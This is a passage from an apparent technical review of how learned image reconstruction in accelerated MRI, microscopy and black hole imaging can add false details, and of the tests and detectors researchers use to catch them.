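The theorem gives a sufficient condition for a false detail. Iagaru and colleagues add a necessary one, for methods whose outputs are realistic and match the measurements to within the noise. For some chosen set of noise patterns, such a method transfers d to x exactly when two things hold:

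- it reproduces x + d perfectly from at least one of its noisy records;
- its error on x + d never exceeds a threshold η, which is at most half the size of d.

Both conditions concern x + d, the image with the suspicious detail, so a researcher can test them without the true image. The researcher simulates a scan of the reconstruction, adds noise, reconstructs the image again and checks whether the detail returns. The detail could be false if the image would still be realistic, and still fit the data, without it. It could also be real, because an accurate reconstruction of a real vessel passes the same test.

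The theory also bounds the size of the errors. In the two-pixel scan with a sum of 10, suppose that (9, 1) and (5, 5) are the only realistic objects and that error is measured by the worse of the two pixels. The objects are then 4 apart. A method that always returns (9, 1) is exactly right on one object and off by 4 on the other. A method that always returns (7, 3) is off by 2 on both, and no method can have a smaller worst-case error. In general, the worst-case error is at least half the distance between the two most different realistic images that fit a record. A method whose output is realistic and fits the record can add false detail of at most the full distance.

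These bounds depend on the scanner, the noise and the range of realistic images, but not on the reconstruction method, so they apply to hand-written priors too. To lower them, a researcher has to change the measurement or narrow the range of objects that could have produced it.

Critics also object that learned reconstruction is unstable. Bhadra and colleagues cite simulations in which small changes to the measurements produced large changes in the image. Conventional methods can be unstable too, as in the example of the two similar coils, where an error of 0.1 grew to 1 without any network. Stability also does not prevent hallucinations. Iagaru and colleagues prove that if a method produces realistic images that hardly change with the noise, it must transfer some details whenever quite different images fit the same record. Adding noise during training, a common way to make networks more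 stable, therefore does not by itself prevent hallucinations.

### Planting a cyst in the skipped lines

Calculating the bounds requires pairs of different images with nearly the same record. Iagaru and colleagues looked for such pairs at eightfold acceleration among more than 16,500 brain slices from the fastMRI collection, but found none close enough because whole brains differ in too many ways. They instead made pairs by adding details to images.

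The researchers took a detail from one patient's scan, removed the part of it that the recorded lines would reveal, and blended the rest into another patient's scan, so the altered image produced almost the same recorded data as the original. In separate examples, they added blood vessels, removed some, replaced the central ventricle (a fluid-filled space) and inserted a cyst of the pineal gland. All four altered images looked realistic. The changes did not appear when a U-Net reconstructed the images, so a fast scan of a patient who really had that cyst would have shown a normal brain.

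The result was different for a larger mass, because much of its signal lay in the recorded lines. Removing that signal left something that no longer looked like the original mass. A method whose output matches the recorded data therefore could not have invented the mass from that scan. The test assesses each detail separately, which is more useful to a radiologist than a score for the whole image.

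In a larger test, Iagaru and colleagues replaced the ventricle in 2,000 scans and kept 1,686 pairs that passed their checks. The U-Net's worst error on each pair was usually of the same order as the distance between the two images, and rarely as low as the theoretical minimum of half that distance. To reach that minimum, the U-Net would have had to produce an image between the two, like (7, 3) in the two-pixel case.

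These experiments probably exaggerate the risk in a modern hospital. Iagaru and colleagues merged the data from all the coils to simulate a single-coil scanner, but keeping the coils separate would have revealed some of the planted details. Also, the fastMRI radiologists had already rejected many images at eightfold acceleration.

### Deep Resolve Boost in the clinic

Siemens Healthineers sells a learned reconstruction tool called Deep Resolve Boost. *Deep Resolve*, an article by Behl, one of the company's marketing managers, presents it as a remedy for image noise and part of a package that can shorten waiting times and help patients who cannot tolerate long scans. *The current status of AI accelerated MRI techniques in clinical use* (Haller, 2025) lists fewer motion artifacts and lower costs as further advantages of faster scanning, and notes that AI acceleration can work for almost any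 part of the body.

*Deep Learning Reconstruction of Accelerated MRI* (Bosbach, Merdes and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in which the reconstruction seems to have gone wrong. A 30-year-old man with hip pain had two scans in one examination, a conventional one of 3 minutes 3 seconds and an accelerated one of 2 minutes 3 seconds with Deep Resolve Boost. The conventional images showed an intact joint, but the accelerated ones showed cartilage peeling away from the bone and a diffuse cartilage defect on the head of the femur. The false damage appeared in at least 11 consecutive images, so to a radiologist who checked them, the neighbouring slices would have seemed to confirm it.

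The scans differed in more than the reconstruction, which makes the case less clear-cut. The accelerated scan had a finer resolution, with pixels about a quarter of the area, and measured each line once instead of twice. Both changes add noise, which made the network's task harder. Bosbach and colleagues also treated the conventional scan as the truth, without inspecting the joint itself. A single case can show that a problem is possible but is little evidence of how often it occurs.

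A larger study by Hakim and colleagues, in the *American Journal of Neuroradiology*, compared standard brain scans with accelerated ones that used the same tool. Iagaru and colleagues quote its main results. Image quality was unchanged or better in 95.7% of sequences (individual series of images within an examination). But 84.8% of the accelerated sequences contained new artifacts, often in the brainstem and the deep grey matter. The hippocampus, brainstem and cerebellum were also less clearly outlined.

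If both percentages refer to the same sequences, at least 80% of them were rated as good as or better than the standard scan and also contained a new artifact. The 84.8% includes artifacts of every kind, so the share with a false sign of disease can be no higher and may be much lower. Hakim and colleagues describe two patients whose scans had new artifacts in the temporal lobes that could have been mistaken for disease. Other images from the same examinations, including high-resolution 3D ones, showed no lesions there.

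### Studies that found equal or better quality

Many clinical comparisons favour the faster scans. *Accelerating brain T2-weighted imaging using artificial intelligence–assisted compressed sensing* reports on 98 patients whose scan time fell from 159 seconds to 35. Two observers found no significant difference in overall quality between the standard scan and the fast one with learned reconstruction. AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, described Altmann and colleagues' study of 211 people, 79 of whom had confirmed strokes. The fast and conventional scans were interchangeable on most measures, and the fast ones received higher ratings for image quality and diagnostic confidence.

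*Deep Learning-Based Image Quality Enhancement Combining Denoising and Super-Resolution* compared breast images reconstructed from the same raw data with and without Deep Resolve software, so any difference had to come from the reconstruction. The Deep Resolve images had less noise relative to the signal, and readers found structures easier to see.

Most of these results concern how an image looks, so they are compatible with those of Hakim and colleagues. Networks learn to produce clean, sharp images, and an invented vessel can be as sharp as a real one. Readers' higher confidence is a benefit only if they are also right more often. The stroke study is more reassuring than the others because it included many patients with a confirmed disease, but a stroke is often larger than the small structures in the fastMRI examples.

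In a comparison by Lyo and colleagues, readers rated the quality of the learned reconstructions slightly higher on average but agreed poorly with one another, with reliability coefficients between 0.06 and 0.33 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Lyo and colleagues took this as a sign that the two kinds of image were functionally equivalent, but it could also mean that the ratings were too inconsistent to show a difference.

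Reconstruction can affect research measurements as well as diagnoses. *Enhancing Hippocampal Subfield Visualization Through Deep Learning Reconstructed MRI Scans* compares the volumes that the program FreeSurfer calculated for parts of the hippocampus with and without Deep Resolve Boost. The volumes did not differ significantly overall, but they did in three segments. The study suggests that the learned images may allow more precise measurement, but without a reference for the true volumes, nobody can tell which set is more accurate. A research project that scanned patients with one method and healthy volunteers with the other could report a difference in anatomy that came from the reconstruction software.

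### Checking a fast scan

The most direct safeguard is to compare the fast scan with a complete scan of the same person. The fastMRI organisers could do this for every test case because they made the fast scans by deleting lines from complete ones. The comparison is exact, but a real fast scan can differ in other ways because the signal fades while the scanner collects each group of lines. Muckley and colleagues therefore recommend confirming results on scans that were actually accelerated before using a method on patients. Taking the fast and complete scans separately, as in the hip case, allows this but introduces other differences, such as movement between scans.

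Reader studies are most informative when readers can compare the images with a reference, because a radiologist who sees only the fast scan cannot identify a realistic false vessel. The six fastMRI radiologists had the complete scans but still did not agree closely on the rankings, mainly because two of the finalists were so similar. On a scale from 0 to 1, their agreement was 0.46 at fourfold acceleration and 0.39 at eightfold.

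A task-based test measures whether readers find the disease. *Super-Resolution Deep Learning Reconstruction for T2*-Weighted Images* (Asari, Yasaka and colleagues, 2025) tested the detection of microbleeds, tiny traces of past bleeding in the brain, in 69 patients. The reference was a different type of MRI scan, so an invented microbleed would count as an error however convincing it looked. A network that also sharpened the image improved detection compared with an ordinary learned reconstruction. Because both methods used learned priors, the study does not show how either compares with a conventional scan.

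In a hospital, the easiest check is often another sequence from the same examination, like the 3D images that ruled out the suspected findings in the two patients in Hakim and colleagues' study. Repeating the fast scan is more useful if the scanner collects different lines the second time, because the network then has to fill in different missing data. A physicist could also add or remove a suspicious detail, as Iagaru and colleagues did, and check whether the recorded data fit one version better than the other. Their method needs a linear forward model and someone to choose a realistic detail, so it suits doubtful cases better than routine screening.

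Bosbach and colleagues wrote in 2024 that there were no standards for documenting what such tools add to an image or where their use should stop. They suggested that regulation might help and asked for access to the training data, partly because a tool trained on adults may not work equally well on children. They also proposed having a person or a second or third AI tool review the images. A second tool trained on similar scans may share the first one's prior, and agreement between the two would then be weak evidence, as it is between two cryo-EM half-maps aligned to the same reference.

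## Microscopy: atoms and cell structures added by image restoration

A microscope image taken with a weak beam or a short exposure is noisy. A stronger beam can damage the sample, and a longer exposure blurs anything that moves. Many laboratories therefore record a noisy image and remove the noise afterwards with a neural network. Similar networks sharpen images beyond the resolution of the microscope, or predict how a slice of tissue would look after chemical staining. All three kinds of network can add structures that the sample does not contain.

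### What the networks learn

A denoising network usually learns from pairs of images, each a noisy and a clean image of the same thing. Researchers can make these pairs by taking a second image of the sample with high laser power or a long exposure, or by adding artificial noise to a clean image (Laine, Arganda-Carreras and colleagues, 2021, *Avoiding a replication crisis in deep-learning-based bioimage analysis*). For super-resolution, the pair is a blurred image and a sharp one from a better microscope. For virtual staining, the pair is an image of unstained tissue and one of the same tissue after staining.

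Other methods learn a generative prior from sharp images alone. *Unbiased Diffusion Variational Inversion via Principled Posterior Matching* (2026) trains its prior on more than 10,000 images that show only four cell structures: microtubules, the endoplasmic reticulum, clathrin-coated pits and actin filaments.

Many networks learn from pairs of images by minimising the squared error in each pixel. Suppose ten training images could all have produced the same noisy patch, and seven of them have an atom in the middle. The output with the smallest squared error is the average of the ten, which shows an atom at 70% of full brightness. Such a network therefore tends to produce faint or blurred features where the data are ambiguous.

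Developers often use a generative adversarial network (GAN) to get sharper results. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish restored images from real target images, and the restoration network learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. No real image contains an atom at 70% brightness, so the restoration network has to show a full atom or none. It will sometimes be wrong, and the error will have full contrast.

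CycleGAN, a widely used variant, learns from separate sets of source and target images that don't need to be paired. It is trained so that translating an output back reproduces the source. This does not guarantee a correct translation, because the output can contain hidden information that lets the network reconstruct the source. The discriminator compares the outputs with the target set as a whole. If every target image contains a tumour, an output without one is easy to recognise as fake, so the network can reduce its training loss by adding tumours.

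### Tumours that came from the training mix

Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018), in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, tested this on synthetic brain scans. Their networks translated between two types of MRI image, Flair and T1, which show the same tissue with different contrast. They had 1,700 image slices, half with a tumour, and used 1,400 for training and 300 for testing. They varied the share of tumour images in the target set from 0% to 100% in eleven steps. At each step they trained a CycleGAN, a GAN that used paired images, and a network that used paired images and only a pixel-by-pixel error, for a total of 33 networks. A separate classifier judged whether each translated image showed a tumour.

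With CycleGAN, more test images were classified as having a tumour when more of the target images had one, although the test scans stayed the same. CycleGAN removed tumours when trained with only healthy targets and added them to healthy brains when trained with only tumour targets. The paired GAN gave steadier classifications, but its pixel errors still varied with the proportion of tumour images. The network without a discriminator failed clearly only when its training set had no tumours. It could translate healthy brains even after training on only tumour images, probably because those images also contain healthy tissue.

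The classifier was right only 80% of the time, so the exact proportions are uncertain, and a target set made up entirely of tumours is an extreme case. But a researcher with unpaired images may not know how the two sets differ, especially in features that nobody has labelled. Cohen and colleagues advised doctors not to interpret translated images directly, but did not object to using them as extra training data for other software.

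### Platinum atoms missing from the reference

A network can also add features without a discriminator. Vincent, Manzorro and colleagues (2021), in *Developing and Evaluating Deep Neural Network-based Denoising for Nanoparticle TEM Images*, trained a U-Net with squared error to denoise electron microscope images of a catalyst made of platinum particles on cerium oxide. Reactions happen at particular surface sites, often only a few atoms in size, that can rearrange within milliseconds, so each frame lasted 25 milliseconds. Empty regions of a frame received an average of 0.45 electrons per pixel, so about 64% of the pixels there recorded nothing.

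No clean images of the real particles existed at that speed, so the team simulated 17,955 images from 855 atomic models and typically trained on about 5,500. To test the surfaces, they simulated 308 new images with various defects and added random noise to each one 25 times, giving 7,700 noisy images. They then compared the atomic columns in the output with those in the original. (A column is a row of atoms lined up along the beam, which appears as a single dot.)

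In one example, the denoised image had three surface columns that the reference structure lacked. With different noise on the same structure, the network recovered the surface exactly. Vincent and colleagues think random clusters of electrons sometimes look enough like an atom for the network to fill one in.

They used four measures of accuracy. Precision is the share of columns in the output that are real, and recall is the share of real columns that the output contains. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The Jaccard index is the number of correct columns divided by the number that appear in either image.

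| Surface columns, 7,700 images | Median | First quartile |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Precision | 1.0 | 0.93 |
| Jaccard index | 0.93 | 0.87 |

Recall also had a median of 1.0 and varied slightly less than precision, so the network was somewhat more likely to add a column than to miss one. A precision of 0.93 means that about one in 15 columns in the network's output was false. Based on the median Jaccard index, at least half the images had some error at the surface, usually a single column. Yet on a separate set of simulated images, the network's average SSIM, the similarity score used in the fastMRI contest, was 0.99. In the interior of the particles, where the atoms repeat regularly, the medians were all 1.0.

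The team also devised a check that needs no reference image. For each column in the output, it compares two explanations of the raw pixels at that spot: an atom as bright as the network drew it, or empty space with 0.45 electrons per pixel. Electron counts follow a Poisson distribution, so the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is

Σxᵢ · ln(b / 0.45) − n(b − 0.45)

where xᵢ are the raw counts in the n pixels and b is the brightness in the output. If b is 0.55, for example, the data favour an atom when the raw pixels average more than about 0.50 electrons.

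In a test on about 65,000 columns from simulated images, columns with reported values of 0.005 or more were almost always real, and those with values of −0.006 or less were almost always false. Many columns fell between these cut-offs. Only about half of the real columns reached the upper one, as their median value was 0.0052. Most false columns had values near zero. This would be expected if chance clusters of electrons produced them, because the same clusters would also raise their values in the check.

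Vincent and colleagues averaged 40 successive frames of the real microscope data, which improved the signal-to-noise ratio about sixfold. The denoised single frame closely resembled this average. This resemblance is good evidence for atoms that stayed in place for the whole second, but it can't confirm an atom that moved after 25 milliseconds. The same laboratory has since applied deep denoising to moving surfaces (Crozier and colleagues, *Science*, 2025, cited in *Machine Learning Pipeline for Denoising Low Signal-To-Noise Ratio*, 2025).

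### Buildings in a portrait

In ptychography, a focused beam illuminates overlapping parts of an object and software combines the resulting diffraction patterns into an image. *Position-Blind Ptychography* (Welker, Kuger and colleagues, 2026) simulates a version meant for single proteins. Each X-ray pulse destroys the protein it hits, so every pattern comes from a new copy and nobody knows where the beam hit it. The software has to work out the image and 100 beam positions together.

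There were too few X-ray images of single proteins to train a prior, so the researchers trained it on 30,000 images made from aerial photographs. They then ran the software on ten test images of the same kind. When the noise had about nine times the power of the signal, the software located 69% of the beam positions to within about a pixel with the prior, and none without any prior.

They then reconstructed a photograph of a human face using the aerial prior. At the highest noise level, the result contained rectangular structures like buildings, and the eyes were too smooth. A hand-made penalty produced flat patches, and using no prior left the image full of noise. The test used a single simulated portrait and a deliberate mismatch between faces and aerial views, so it gives little indication of how often such errors occur. The rectangles were easy to spot because everyone knows what a face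 looks like, but a false substructure in an unfamiliar protein would be much harder to recognise.

The software's own error estimates did not help much. In another test, Welker and colleagues placed the beam only over the central quarter of the object, leaving the outer part poorly measured. The estimated uncertainty rose there, as it should, when no prior was used, but it did not reflect the poor coverage well with the learned prior. The spread among three separate reconstructions was somewhat more informative but did not clearly mark the outer region.

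### Recent tests on fluorescence images

In fluorescence microscopy, researchers can often check a sharpened image against one from a better instrument. *DeBCR* reports such a comparison for blurred images of the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus*. Of the eight networks compared, five, including a U-Net and a diffusion model, added false patterns. One added none but recovered less detail. The other two, including DeBCR, recovered fine detail with no false patterns reported. The developers judged the results by inspecting selected regions, which is weaker evidence than counting false patterns across many images.

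*Cellpose3*, which presents a tool for restoring images and outlining cells, compared the rates of false cells the software detected in noisy images before and after restoration and found them similar. This is reassuring for cell counting, but the comparison would not detect a false structure inside a real cell.

*DeepCristae, a CNN for the restoration of mitochondria cristae* describes a test of whether retraining would change the result. Ten networks were trained to restore the inner folds of mitochondria, and their average scores hardly varied. But all ten training sets came from the same 24 images, so the networks could easily share an error. The paper also warns that the tool may give invalid results on other specimens.

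Automated detectors work best when the false content conflicts with the measurement. *HalluGen* (2025) describes a detector for restored images in general that compares the input with the output and needs no reference image. Its score is the chance that it rates a random image containing a hallucination as more suspicious than a random image without one, so guessing would score 0.5. The detector scored 0.91 when the hallucination contradicted the input and 0.77 when it was consistent with the input. On the outputs of real restoration networks, it scored 0.73.

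### Detecting false tissue in virtual stains

Pathologists usually stain tissue with two dyes, hematoxylin and eosin, which colour cell nuclei blue or purple and most other material pink. A virtual staining network produces a similar picture from the natural glow of unstained tissue. *Autonomous Quality and Hallucination Assessment for Virtual Tissue Staining and Digital Pathology* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes AQuA, a detector for the network's errors. AQuA converts the virtually stained picture back to its unstained form and forward again several times, so that errors accumulate, and a classifier then examines the resulting sequence of images.

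AQuA classified about 2,100 kidney images with 99.8% accuracy and about 2,400 lung images with 97.8% accuracy. It also rejected images that three pathologists had accepted without the real stain for comparison. Two of the kidney examples were missing several nuclei.

These figures are less impressive than they look, because the labels describe the staining network rather than each image. Huang and colleagues labelled images "poor" if they came from a network whose training had stopped early, and "good" if they came from a fully trained one. AQuA accepted one lung image that the pathologists rejected. The image consisted almost entirely of red blood cells, which were rare in AQuA's training data. AQuA's answer still counted as correct, because the image came from a fully trained network and was therefore labelled "good".

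Falahkheirkhah and colleagues (2024) criticise that design in *Hallucination Detection in Virtually-Stained Histology*, because well-trained networks hallucinate too. They tested detectors on 140 staining networks across seven tasks and compared each virtual image with a real stain. They scored each detector by how much the average quality of the remaining images improves as a user discards the images it rates least reliable. Discarding at random scores 0%, and discarding in the true order of quality, worst first, scores 100%.

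The paper's own detector averaged 52.4%. It checks whether the staining network's internal activity on a new image resembles its activity on training images that it stained well. Comparing the outputs of ten separately trained networks scored 42.4%, and comparing four scored only 13.3%. One possible reason is that the networks "hallucinate alike". Two detectors based on translating back and forth, as AQuA does, scored −3.8% and 3.3%, but these were simpler methods with default settings, not AQuA's trained classifier.

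The study counts any large difference from the real stain as a hallucination, so a virtual image can score badly for correctly leaving out a blemish on the real slide. Oh and colleagues also found that networks with fewer hallucinations were not necessarily easier to monitor, so a laboratory would have to test the detector separately from the virtual stain.

### Checking a restored image

Laine and colleagues recommend that users test a network on their own samples, even if its developers have already tested it. For denoising, this means taking a few matching images with a long exposure or a strong laser on the same microscope. If the restored image is no closer to this ground truth than the raw image is, the network is not helping. The comparison requires keeping the raw image, which also lets others repeat the restoration with different software.

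Sometimes part of the sample supplies the ground truth. *Deep learning-based aberration compensation improves contrast and resolution in fluorescence microscopy* describes a network for thick samples, where images become more distorted with depth. The developers took sharp images from near the surface, distorted them artificially and trained the network to undo the distortion. The training images therefore come from the right sample and microscope, but they don't include structures found only deep inside the sample.

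A denoised image may show the right shapes with the wrong brightness. Laine and colleagues doubt that researchers can safely measure absolute intensity after denoising, because the output brightness may not be proportional to the input brightness. In the earlier example, the atom's 70% brightness reflected how many training images had an atom there, not the strength of the signal. It is safer to measure intensity on the raw image.

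For publications, they suggest reporting the software version, the main training settings, the number and origin of the test images, the scores, and the reason for accepting those scores. They also ask researchers to deposit the training data, so that a reader could see, for instance, that a network had learned only four cell structures.

Several of these safeguards fail when a structure is new and no ground truth exists. Expert inspection works for familiar structures, but Laine and colleagues advise against relying on it for new phenomena, especially if the feature is hard to see in the raw data. Good scores on known structures don't show that the network can handle an unknown one. *Frequency-Aware Dual-Stream Learning for Balanced Realism and Fidelity in Electron Microscopy Imaging* (2026) warns that its own diffusion model may add false cell structures when the signal is very weak or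 the true structure was rare in training. Detectors can have the same weakness, as AQuA did with red blood cells. A complete methods section makes the problem easier to diagnose but does not show whether the structure is real.

Restored features can be checked against the raw data without ground truth, as with the platinum columns. This check can reject a feature that is inconsistent with the measurements, but not a false one that fits them. Repeat acquisitions help if noise caused the false feature, because a chance cluster of electrons is unlikely to recur in the same place. They help less if the feature comes mainly from the prior, and they cannot distinguish a false atom from a real one that was present for only one frame.

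Nieto and Hamui (2026), in *From Conventional Image Processing to Artificial Intelligence in Electron Microscopy*, conclude that software cannot guarantee the recovery of information the microscope did not reliably record, and call for independent validation of reconstructed features. Such validation is often practical for virtual staining, because the tissue is still unstained and the laboratory can stain the same slice chemically. It is harder for a catalyst surface that has already rearranged, because the earlier structure can no longer be imaged.

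## Black hole images: testing whether the ring came from the method

In April 2019 the Event Horizon Telescope, a network of radio observatories around the world, released the first picture of a black hole. It showed a lopsided ring of light at the centre of the galaxy M87. The ring is about 40 microarcseconds (µas) across, roughly the apparent size of an orange on the Moon. A microscopist can check a restored image against a longer exposure, but no sharper picture of this object existed. Theory had predicted such a ring decades earlier, so astronomers had to ask whether the ring in the picture came from the measurements or from the software.

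### A few Fourier components of the sky

Two radio telescopes observing the same source together measure one Fourier component of its image. If I(x, y) is the brightness of the sky, the ideal measurement is

V(u, v) = ∬ I(x, y) e^(−2πi(ux + vy)) dx dy

where (u, v) is the separation of the two telescopes as seen from the source, counted in wavelengths. Wider separations capture finer detail. The measurements resemble the lines of k-space in an MRI scan, except that astronomers have little choice over which ones they get. Those depend on where the telescopes stand and on the Earth's rotation, which slowly changes each separation.

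*First M87 Event Horizon Telescope Results. IV* (Event Horizon Telescope Collaboration, 2019) describes observations by seven telescopes at five sites on four days in April 2017. Five sites form only ten pairs, and the most widely separated pair can resolve detail of about 25 µas. Most of the Fourier plane was unsampled, so many different images fit the data.

The atmosphere and the instruments also disturb the measurements. If telescope i shifts the phase of its signal by aᵢ, the pair (1, 2) records φ₁₂ + a₁ − a₂ instead of the true phase φ₁₂. Adding the phases around a triangle of telescopes cancels these errors:

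(φ₁₂ + a₁ − a₂) + (φ₂₃ + a₂ − a₃) + (φ₃₁ + a₃ − a₁) = φ₁₂ + φ₂₃ + φ₃₁

This sum is called the *closure phase*. It is more reliable than the separate phases but carries less information. At any moment, five sites give ten phases but only six independent closure phases.

Astronomers can recover more through *self-calibration*. The software starts with a trial image, estimates which telescope errors would best explain the differences between that image and the measurements, corrects the measurements, makes a new image and repeats. The risk is similar to that of aligning cryo-EM particles to a reference, because the software adjusts the data to fit an image.

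Hand-written priors fill the gaps. The traditional method, CLEAN, builds the image from points of light. It repeatedly finds the brightest spot and subtracts the pattern that a point there would have produced. A newer family of methods, regularised maximum likelihood, adjusts a grid of pixels to fit the data while favouring properties such as smoothness. Both usually assume the source lies within a small field of view.

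### Blind teams and test objects

The collaboration first split its imaging experts into four teams and forbade them to discuss their results or the quality of the data. Two teams concentrated on regularised maximum likelihood and two mainly used CLEAN. After seven weeks they submitted their images, and all four showed a ring about 40 µas across that was brighter in the south. The ring's thickness and the distribution of light around it differed substantially between images.

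Working separately kept the teams from copying one another or settling on a shared answer. But they could still make the same mistakes because of what they had in common, including the data, the gaps in it and the knowledge that theory predicted a ring.

In the second stage, the collaboration reduced the role of expert judgement. It wrote three automatic pipelines, one based on CLEAN and two on regularised maximum likelihood, each with five to seven adjustable settings. To choose the settings, it simulated observations of four objects: a ring, a crescent, a filled disc and a pair of blobs. All four produced signals similar to M87's, including a drop to nearly zero at two particular telescope separations, so a poor method could easily have reconstructed one as another.

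The three pipelines ran with 49,308 combinations of settings. A combination passed if its images of M87 fitted the data on all four days and its images of the test objects were, on average, at least as faithful as copies of those objects blurred to the telescope's resolution. About 4% passed. With the best settings for each pipeline, all 12 images of M87 (one per pipeline per day) showed the ring.

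Settings chosen partly using rings might favour rings, so the collaboration repeated the selection, leaving out one test object each time. When it chose the settings using only the ring, the crescent and the blobs, all three pipelines still reconstructed the disc as a disc. This is good evidence that the pipelines do not turn every small source into a ring. However, all four test objects fitted within about 70 µas, so the test did not cover wider objects.

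Other checks separated reliable features from doubtful ones. The ring's diameter was about 40 µas in every image, but its width was about 16 µas in one pipeline and 28 µas in another, partly because CLEAN images receive a final blur. Three bright knots in the lower half of the ring varied between methods, and the collaboration said it could neither confirm nor reject them. One pipeline still produced a ring without both telescopes in Hawaii. It also produced one without the Mexican telescope, but the bright side moved to the opposite edge. Without the sites in Chile or Spain, the reconstruction was poor.

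### A core and knots from the same data

*The jet and resolved features of the central supermassive black hole* (Miyoshi, Kato and Makino, 2022) used the collaboration's published calibrated data to challenge the ring. It reported a bright core with a knot about 33 µas away and a third feature further west. It also reported a faint jet extending much further out, in the same direction as the jet that other telescopes detect at longer wavelengths.

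Miyoshi and colleagues traced the ring to the gaps in the data. With so few measurements, a simple reconstruction turns a single point of light into a bright spot surrounded by false peaks. The nearest false peaks are more than 70% as high as the central one and lie about 45 µas from it, which is close to the ring's published diameter of 42 ± 3 µas. The CLEAN pipeline also searched for light only inside a circle 60 µas wide. When they removed that restriction, the ring broke up and something like their core and knots appeared.

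In one experiment, they simulated noiseless data from a single point. They self-calibrated the data to the published ring, restricted the search to the same small circle, and obtained a ring. When they self-calibrated the same data to two points, they obtained two points. As with Einstein's face in averaged noise, the procedure reproduced the image used to calibrate the data.

This shows that a false ring is possible, but the collaboration's pipeline starts its self-calibration from a point. When Miyoshi and colleagues ran that pipeline on noiseless data from a point, it returned a point. They also ran it on thin rings of about the right size, and it blurred them until the ring shape was unclear, which would be unexpected if the pipeline tended to create rings. They examined only the CLEAN pipeline because they judged the other two too new and difficult to study.

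One of their results does count against the pipeline. In 11 of 12 simulations of a core with a fainter knot, the pipeline lost the knot, so it might have missed such a structure in M87. In its own tests, the collaboration had recovered two blobs a similar distance apart. The two groups simulated different shapes and different errors, and neither has explained the discrepancy.

Agreement with the data does not show which image is correct either. On the first two days, the closure phases of the core-and-knots image typically differed from the measured ones by 40.5°, compared with 38.5° for the ring. On the last two days, the difference was 43.2° for the core-and-knots image and 43.7° for the ring. The core-and-knots image fitted the signal strengths better, but Miyoshi and colleagues had calibrated those strengths to each image before comparing them. Their image also contained over a thousand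 small components, which makes a close fit easier, and a bright spot far to the west that they acknowledged was false.

The Event Horizon Telescope Collaboration's *Imaging Reanalyses of EHT Data*, a brief web statement, replied that the challenge rested on a "flawed understanding" of the collaboration's data and methods, but did not identify the flaw. It said that four independent analyses had found a ring and that the ring appears under a wide range of assumptions, including different fields of view. It also said that these data cannot constrain the large-scale jet.

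In *Comments on "Imaging Reanalyses of EHT Data"* (2022), Miyoshi and colleagues disputed that those analyses were independent. One had reused the collaboration's software, another had used essentially the same method, and a third had started from a ring. They noted that the fourth, by Carilli and Thyagarajan, produced a ring when the starting image was a ring or a disc, but not when it was a point, two points or a broad blob. Rerunning the same software can reveal a computing mistake but not a misleading assumption, so the four analyses are weaker support than the statement implied.

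Miyoshi and colleagues also asked for simulations of sources wider than 70 µas. The collaboration had argued in 2019 that bright emission further out would make the signal vary in ways that an image with a small field of view could not fit. This argument is plausible, but simulating such sources would have tested it directly.

### PRIMO: a prior learned from simulated black holes

Medeiros and colleagues (2023), in *The Image of the M87 Black Hole Reconstructed with PRIMO*, applied a learned prior to the same 2017 data. PRIMO's training set consists of 30,720 snapshots from computer simulations of hot, magnetised gas falling into a black hole. Principal component analysis finds the patterns e₁, e₂, … that best summarise how these snapshots vary, and the algorithm writes the image as

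I = a₁e₁ + a₂e₂ + … + a_K e_K

It then fits the coefficients to the measurements. Each pattern has values across the whole Fourier plane, so coefficients fitted to the measured components also determine the unmeasured ones. In the two-pixel case, suppose the only pattern is (9, 1). A measured sum of 10 sets its coefficient to 1, and the difference of 8 follows from the pattern.

*Principal-Component Interferometric Modeling (PRIMO), an Algorithm for EHT Data I* (2022) gives one argument for this approach. Simulations predict sudden changes in brightness near a black hole, which a smoothness rule would tend to blur. PRIMO's image of M87 shows a ring and is about twice as sharp as the 2019 image.

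In *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), the philosophers Juliusz Doboszewski and Jamee Elder trace that sharpness to the simulations used to train PRIMO. The simulations contain correlations between broad and fine structure, which PRIMO uses to infer detail finer than the telescope can resolve. The training is also partly circular. The black hole's mass affects the size of the simulated rings, and the mass range used in training was based partly on the collaboration's 2019 estimate from the same observations.

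PRIMO's developers tested how much the training set matters. It recovered images of simulated black holes with spins different from those in training. It also recovered black hole images after training on random compact blobs instead of simulations, although it then needed more components. These results suggest that PRIMO can reproduce shapes that were not in its training set, but they don't show that the finest detail in the M87 image is real.

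Doboszewski and Elder propose that astronomers trust a learned method only if its training set is varied and somebody tracks its biases. It should also have passed tests on objects that other methods have already explored, and any results that go beyond theirs should agree with independent evidence. The fine detail in PRIMO's ring goes beyond the earlier images, so those images cannot confirm it.

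### Swapping the prior

One way to test what a prior contributes is to change only the prior. Feng, Bouman and Freeman (2024), in *Event-horizon-scale Imaging of M87\*, under Different Assumptions via Deep Generative Image Priors*, trained four diffusion models on different collections of images and used each as the prior for the same M87 data. Two collections contained black hole images, one from a detailed fluid simulation and the other from a simplified crescent model. The third contained everyday objects such as cars and dogs, and the fourth contained celebrity faces.

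All four priors gave a ring that fitted the data. With the face prior, the software in effect used an eye to make it. The results for 6 April 2017 were:

| Training images | Diameter (µas) | Width (µas) | Brightness of the centre relative to the ring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyday objects | 41.2 ± 5.3 | 12.4 ± 3.4 | 0.07 |
| Faces | 41.7 ± 8.1 | 15.1 ± 6.6 | 0.09 |
| Fluid simulations | 41.2 ± 2.2 | 9.1 ± 3.5 | 0.02 |
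| Simplified crescents | 42.6 ± 2.3 | 19.7 ± 4.2 | 0.25 |

A feature that survives a change of prior probably comes from the data, provided the priors differed beforehand in how likely they made it. The ring's appearance under the two black hole priors is weak evidence that it came from the data, because their training images already contained rings or crescents. Its appearance under the other two priors is much stronger evidence, although everyday pictures contain some round objects. Retraining on more images of the same kind is a weaker test. When Feng and colleagues trained a separate model on each half of the fluid simulations, the two priors gave very similar results on test images.

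The same study shows that a strong prior can add false features. When Feng and colleagues simulated observations of two separate blobs, the fluid-simulation prior added a thin ring to the image. This image fitted the data about as well as the one made with the everyday-object prior, but its correlation with the true image was 0.49, compared with 0.94 for the other. Someone using only the fluid-simulation prior could not have detected the false ring by checking how well the image fitted the data.

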